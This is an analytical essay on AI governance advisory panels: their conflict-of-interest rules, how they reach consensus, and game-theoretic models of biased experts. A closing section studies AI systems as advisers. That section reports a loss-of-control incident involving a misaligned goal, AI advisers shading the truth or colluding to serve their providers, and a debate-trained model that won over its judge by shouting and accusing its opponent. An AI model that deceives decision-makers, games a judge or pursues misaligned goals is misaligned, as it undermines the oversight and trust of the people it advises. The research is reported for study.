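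Tucker and colleagues compare how other international bodies handle conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps the declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The UN's AI panel also keeps declarations confidential, but its *FAQ* doesn't mention a review committee or explain what happens when a member has a conflict.

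"Should a panel's conflicts of interest be made public?" offers an argument for confidentiality. In one of its models, naming an expert's conflict gives him an excuse to act on it, and publishing only the number of conflicted members works better. The UN panel, with 40 members, is large enough for that, but the model assumes that ties are hidden and that each expert files a report under his own name. The UN panel publishes its members' employers and issues a single joint text. Publishing the number of members with grants or shares would still tell ministers something about how the panel leans, but it would not make any member more honest.

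The EU's rules go furthest on disclosure, since the Commission must publish every expert's declaration online. The excuse effect should also be weaker there, because the EU bars providers' employees from its panel, which removes the strongest ties to industry.

### Consensus and visible dissent

The UN panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus. Its first report represents a "broad consensus", and "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Tucker and colleagues think the report hides the disputes a minister most needs to know about.

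The criticism is partly fair. The report lists seven areas in which the panel can't yet draw confident conclusions, including the effect of AI on jobs and the risk that it helps someone start a pandemic, and notes that economic forecasts diverge. But it doesn't show how the panel's members disagree with each other. Suppose their average estimate of some danger is 20%. All 40 might put it near 20%, or 30 might put it at 5% and the other ten at 65%. The consensus sentence could be the same in both cases, although a minister would have much more reason to ask questions in the second.

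The panel had only three months between its first meeting and its report, which it called preliminary. In that time it held one three-day meeting in person and over 60 online. But surveying 40 people takes less time than negotiating a text. The models of reputation suggest that members who want to look competent will defend a text in public once they have agreed on it, so the panel should collect individual estimates before drafting starts. Under the same models, members should confer before giving estimates only when the general view is already strong, which is not the case for AI risk.

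Under the safety report's 2024 principles, the chair tries to bring the advisers to a consensus and decides if they can't agree. Advisers who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. These procedures applied to the first edition, but the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page still described them in July 2025, while the team was working on the second.

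Only the advisers whom governments nominate, not the scientists who write the report, can add a footnote, so a footnote would record a country's objection more often than a scientist's. Many objections are also settled during drafting, before any footnote is needed. Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high'* quotes Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, on early drafts that Ireland thought said too little about human rights. Ireland objected, and the writers fixed the later versions. That probably improved the report, but readers could not see that anyone had disagreed.

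The safety report's contributors hold opposed views. Its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who warns that AI could threaten human survival, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that people should treat AI as a normal technology. A minister would learn a lot from seeing which passages each would have changed.

The EU panel votes on its most important decisions. A qualified alert needs votes from a majority of all members, or 31 of 60, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against. The Commission's call lists eight areas of expertise. If the experts were spread evenly, each area would have seven or eight, and experts in one area who discovered a danger would have to persuade at least 23 colleagues from other areas.

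Most of those colleagues could not see some of the evidence. The expert in charge of a task, called a rapporteur, may ask for a company's internal information if a third of the panel supports the request. The AI Office then decides whether to demand it from the company, and only the rapporteur and the contributors to that task may see it. So when the panel votes on a danger, most members rely partly on what a few others tell them.

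In the committee models, a high threshold also means that a member can vote for an alert on weaker evidence of his own. He considers the case in which his vote is decisive, and here that means 30 colleagues already support the alert. The AI Office should therefore not treat 31 votes as 31 separate findings. An alert with 29 supporters fails, and whether anyone outside the panel hears of their support depends on its rules of procedure, since the Commission's call makes no provision for minority opinions.

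### Dividing the work by subject

The UN panel's report covers seven areas, including the science of AI, the economy, and a combined area for security and the environment. The panel may set up working groups as needed. Before the UN settled the design, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that each working group publish its own report and an update six months later. The full committee would draft the annual report from these.

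The most useful part of the Oxford proposal is that each group would publish its draft as soon as the group had approved it. In the models, passing a report through a parent committee rarely improves it, and a biased chair does the most damage to the most precise reports ("When does handing a question to a subcommittee distort the advice?"). If the groups publish first, anyone can compare their wording with the final version.

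Dividing experts by subject creates a problem when a danger falls between groups. For example, in the UN panel's press release on its September brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio names three conditions that researchers had long thought could lead to a loss of control: an AI system has a misaligned goal, it is able to pursue that goal, and its surroundings allow it to. All three were present in the OpenAI incident. Specialists in the science of AI would be best placed to notice the goal, security specialists the ability, and governance specialists the surroundings that allowed it.

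If these specialists had worked in separate groups, each group might have judged its own finding too minor to report. The UN panel avoided this by writing a brief that cut across its subject areas. However, thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, and the panel released this one as an "advance unedited version" in time for the gathering of world leaders in New York. A member's ties also matter most in a document about a named company.

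The EU's panel has no standing groups. For each task, the secretariat and the panel's chair pick a rapporteur and contributors, taking account of their expertise, availability and conflicts of interest. This prevents the self-selection that can fill specialist committees with people who have an unusual stake in the subject. But the AI Office runs the secretariat jointly with the Commission's research centre, so the body that receives the advice helps choose who gives it. This is harmless in the models, where the decision-maker only wants to make the right decision, but a real regulator may want to avoid a fight with a powerful company and could pick a rapporteur who is unlikely to start one.

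In the safety report, chapter leads and writers work under a chair who has the final say on the wording. A moderately biased chair probably wouldn't change broad conclusions, such as that AI systems are becoming more capable, but could more easily affect the choice between "plausible" and "likely". Bengio, the chair, has at least made his position public. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he called for the licensing of frontier AI. Readers who know this can allow for bias, though they might disagree about what bias to expect.

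Critics of the UN panel also disagree about which way its report leans. Tucker and colleagues find it unclear why the report gives so much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* argues that such warnings serve the industry because they advertise how powerful its products are. A minister should read the same passage as tilted towards precaution or towards the companies, depending on which critic is right.

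### Whom the panels serve

Governments have much tighter control over the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. Its member governments help decide which questions it examines, review the drafts, approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and set the rules on conflicts of interest. The UN's biodiversity panel works in a similar way. The Council on Foreign Relations article, whose author had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, reports that these countries wanted governments to have some say over the AI panel's administration and experts, but richer countries refused. The two sides settled on a vague resolution that didn't specify how the panel would make its rules.

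No government has to approve the AI panel's findings, so the panel avoids the climate panel's line-by-line negotiations, in which any government can hold up a sentence it dislikes. It can also work faster. Climate assessments take six or seven years, and an assessment of AI that took that long would be too outdated to be useful. The drawback is that governments can disown the AI panel's report more easily than a climate report, because they never approved its text line by line.

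The UN also has interests in the subject. The same article describes UN agencies competing for donors' money and for authority over AI. Nine officials from UN bodies served as rapporteurs in the secretariat that supported the report, which calls a UN-based platform a "promising option" for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. As a precaution, the staff who helped draft the report answered to the panel on content, and the panel had full discretion over what to include. Tucker and colleagues still want a clearer separation, because the UN office that runs the secretariat has its own policy aims.

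The UN panel fits the models less well than the EU's because it doesn't advise a single decision-maker. An expert's bias depends on whom he advises, and the UN panel advises governments that want very different things. An expert whose ideal level of precaution is 0.5 is biased by 0.1 towards precaution when he advises a government that wants 0.4, and by 0.1 against it when he advises one that wants 0.6. No choice of members could make the panel neutral for both. The best it can do is publish enough about its members and their disagreements for each government to adjust for the bias itself.

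The EU panel advises one office, which has legal powers over the companies and can demand evidence on the panel's behalf. That ability to get evidence may matter more than who sits on the panel. The UN panel warns that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, but Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel relies heavily on such evidence. It has no power to order a test or find out which results a company has withheld. Even if no member had a conflict of interest, the panel would still be summarising what developers had chosen to release.

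## What if the advisers are AI systems?

Ministers and company boards can also ask AI systems for advice. The companies that provide these systems have a stake in many of the answers, especially those about AI risk. Researchers have therefore begun to treat an AI system as one more expert whose aims may differ from the decision-maker's. Its aim here means the ranking of outcomes that its training and its provider's instructions lead it to pursue, even if nobody chose that ranking.

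### Several advisers, none with her aims

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask how well a person can do by consulting several AI advisers when none of them wants what she wants. Each provider first fixes how its system will respond in every situation. She learns these rules, questions the systems and acts on what she has learned. Every party scores each combination of action a and state y between 0 and 1. Her score is u, and the providers' scores are U₁ to U_k. The condition is that some non-negative weights adding up to 1, and some constant c, satisfy

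| w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε

for every action and state. In words, a weighted mixture of the providers' aims must come within ε of her own. In any equilibrium among the providers, she then does at least as well as with one perfectly aligned adviser, minus 2ε. The proof assumes that an aligned adviser could tell her which action is best. If she instead tries out all the systems and then uses only the best one, she doesn't need that assumption.

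Their appendix has an example about a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The same numbers can describe a regulator who must restrict or release an AI system that is dangerous with probability 2/3. She has two AI advisers. The provider of one always prefers restriction, and the provider of the other, a developer, always prefers release.

| Payoff to | Dangerous, restricted | Dangerous, released | Safe, restricted | Safe, released |
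|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cautious provider | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Developer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In every column, the two providers' payoffs add up to hers, so the condition holds with no error. (The payoffs run from 0 to 2 here, but the scale makes no difference.)

Suppose each provider designs its adviser as if it were the only one. The cautious adviser always reports danger, because the decision-maker would restrict the system anyway. The developer's adviser reports "safe" for every safe system and for half of the dangerous ones. After a "safe" report from the developer's adviser, the system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and the decision-maker releases it. Her expected payoff is 1.67, the same as if she restricted every system without asking anyone. It would be 2 if she knew which systems were safe.

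This can't last once the providers take each other into account. The cautious provider's expected payoff is 0.67, and it would rise to 1.33 if its adviser told the truth. The developer would lose but couldn't prevent it. The two providers' payoffs add up to hers, so whenever she gets less than 2, at least one provider would gain from her knowing the truth, and its adviser can tell her. With two cautious advisers, neither provider has that motive. If both advisers' aims always favour restriction, so does any mixture of them, so ε is at least 1/2. The guarantee then falls to 1, less than she gets without advice.

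In the running example, any two advisers with opposed biases meet the condition exactly, even if both are extremists who would reveal nothing in cheap talk. If their biases are b and −b, for example, the average of their losses is her loss plus b², a constant. But the good result comes from commitment rather than competition, since a single expert who could bind himself in advance would also be honest. Competition matters in cases like the regulator's, where an adviser gains by shading the truth even if it must commit to a rule.

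Collina and colleagues justify assuming commitment on the grounds that a deployed system's weights are fixed and retraining is expensive. That seems only partly right, since a provider can change a system's instructions without retraining it. They also expect cheap talk to become the better description as AI systems retain more between sessions.

They also tested whether mixtures of advisers' aims come close to a person's own. In one test, a language model told to judge like an everyday person stood in for the human, and 100 rewordings of that instruction produced 100 imperfect advisers. All scored 1,000 moral scenarios. The best mixture had about 52% less squared error than the best single adviser. When the target was people's average ratings of films, the reduction was about 75%. A plain average of the advisers did poorly, and for films it was worse than the best single adviser. In simulated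 markets of up to six advisers, the user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and adding a second adviser usually helped her considerably.

These tests are encouraging but easier than the real problem. Rewordings of one instruction differ less than rival companies do, although tests with six deliberately different viewpoints, including a utilitarian's and a lawyer's, gave similar results. More seriously, the tests of mixtures measured average error, while ε is the largest error in any case that matters. A mixture could match a regulator's aims on a thousand everyday questions and still be far from them on a rare disaster.

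### An adviser that never settles

The advisers in that model choose rules and keep to them, but the messages from Calvano and colleagues' learning program keep changing in cycles when the program is biased. For each level of risk, the program keeps a running estimate of the reward from each message. It usually sends the message with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. When its aims matched the decision-maker's and there were 21 possible levels, it always reached at least 98% of the value of full information, but never 100%, because she had to allow for the random messages.

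To see how the cycles arise, suppose the bias is 0.1 and the true level is 0.30. The program does best if she chooses 0.40, so it learns to send a message that it has been using for a higher level. She then responds to that message with a lower action, which no longer suits the program at the higher level, so there it switches to a message used for still higher levels. Eventually the program stops using the lowest message, except in random trials. She can then infer almost nothing from that message, so she responds to it with about 1/2. The program learns that this response suits it when the level is near the middle, and her response to the message begins to fall again. Only the highest levels share a message that stays the same.

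The expert in Crawford and Sobel's model works out how the decision-maker will interpret each message. The program instead adjusts its message at one level without allowing for how the change alters her reading of the same message at other levels, and its experiments keep every message slightly away from its equilibrium meaning. Human experts who learn by trial and error might behave the same way, so the program differs from the expert in the theory but not necessarily from real experts.

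The decision-maker benefits from the cycling only because the model assumes that she always knows what the program's messages currently mean. A minister who consulted such a system twice a year would be interpreting its messages by an outdated code. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that if the decision-maker learns more slowly than the program does, the advice may become less informative and could even collapse into babbling.

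### Language models in the cheap-talk game

Most AI advisers in use are language models, which have had no training in this game. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight of them the expert's role in the running example, with biases of up to 0.12, and collected 39,569 messages. The models typically announced the true state plus their bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. The models did not round their reports or hide anything. Telling a model to maximise its own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

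A decision-maker who knows the adviser's bias can subtract it from the adviser's number and learn everything the adviser knows. If she takes the number at face value, she in effect lets the adviser decide. At a bias of 0.12, her loss is then 0.014, compared with 0.035 in the best equilibrium.

The newer models in the study could play the equilibrium. When the instructions stated how many ranges it has, they named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the older models almost never did. But using ranges raised the model's own loss in 29 of 32 cases, because the simulated decision-maker learned from the messages how to decode them. Honesty therefore also tended to lower the model's loss, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues say that their results can't show what the models would do if vagueness lowered it. The instructions also gave the bias as a number, whereas a bias acquired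 in training may not be constant.

### Two models arguing before a judge

A decision-maker can also have two AI systems argue opposite sides and then judge between them. Researchers call this debate, and they study it mainly as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. The best evidence on human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In that study, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic language model, each defended one of two statements about a little-known scientific or technical subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the judges began with a false belief about the subject.

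| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One model argues for one answer | 51% | 49% |
| Two models argue, one judge | 41% | 58% |
| Two models argue, judges vote | 43% | 63% |
| Two models argue, judges vote, weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |

The study had 507 participants. One-sided advice did not help, but the three gains from debate were statistically significant. Still, 58% accuracy is not much better than a coin toss. The judges' confidence was informative, since those who rated it at 75 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 74% of the time. Letting the judges discuss the question after the debate added nothing.

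The debaters' disagreement helped the judges, although conflicting advice had not helped the students in the committee experiments. The difference may be that the debaters gave reasons and not just numbers.

The results with AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checks its claims. In the study, one model solved a programming or logic problem, another acted as a critic that was free to agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings, and both conditions held in those three. In the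 other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judges checked less when they had a critic. One of these judges checked the solution for itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

Rebuttals made almost no difference in that study, although in the theory of human experts a right of reply can be necessary to make experts disclose everything they know. The theory concerns experts who would mislead if they could, whereas the critics in this study were free to say what they thought. Replies may matter more when researchers train the debaters to win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that an extra turn for rebuttal largely made up for a weak judge. But the model also used that turn to write in capital letters and accuse its opponent, and the judge was easily swayed.

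### Shared errors

AI models' mistakes are much more alike than those of human experts, so fewer of them cancel out when a panel's advice is combined. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

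Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If N forecasters are equally good and every pair has correlation r, together they are worth N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent forecasters. By this formula, the three models are worth 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people are worth between 1.9 and 2.5. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten copies of the same model are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

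A minister who gets the same answer from three systems should therefore treat it as little more than one opinion. That may be hard, because several advisers who agree create pressure to follow them even when they are wrong, as *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) notes.

Competition between providers doesn't correct a mistake that all the advisers make. In the model of Collina and colleagues, all the advisers have the same information, and the guarantee compares how well the person they advise does with how well she would do with one aligned adviser who has that information too. If they all misread the same evaluation, she does as well as she would with an aligned adviser who misread it.

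### Collusion and unknown aims

The same guarantee rules out only changes that one provider would make alone. The providers whose aims make up the mixture can't all gain by hiding the truth unless they can pay each other, because their weighted payoffs add up to the regulator's. Suppose a release is worth ten times as much to the developer as in the table. The condition still holds, with the developer's weight cut to a tenth of what it was. If the cautious adviser went back to always reporting danger, its provider would lose 0.67 and the developer would gain 3.33, so any payment between those amounts from the developer to the provider would leave both better off and the regulator worse off. A company that owned both advisers wouldn't need a payment. Two copies of one model that argue opposite sides differ only in their instructions, and they might lean the same way on a question about regulating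 their own provider.

The decision-maker can look up who employs a scientist, but an AI adviser may have acquired a leaning in training that its provider never intended and doesn't know about. Collina and colleagues consider the favorable case in which each system's aim is right on average and the errors are independent. By their formula, with two actions and two states, 254 such advisers are enough for a 95% chance that a simple average of their aims comes within 0.1 of the decision-maker's. If the systems learned from the same data, their aims may all be off in the same direction, in which case adding more advisers won't correct the error.

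One advantage of an AI adviser over a panel member is that she can ask it hundreds of questions with known answers and measure how it leans. In the cheap-talk tests, 200 questions at each level of bias were enough to reveal the pattern. But few questions about the gravest AI risks have known answers, so she would have to assume that it leans the same way on those as on easier questions.
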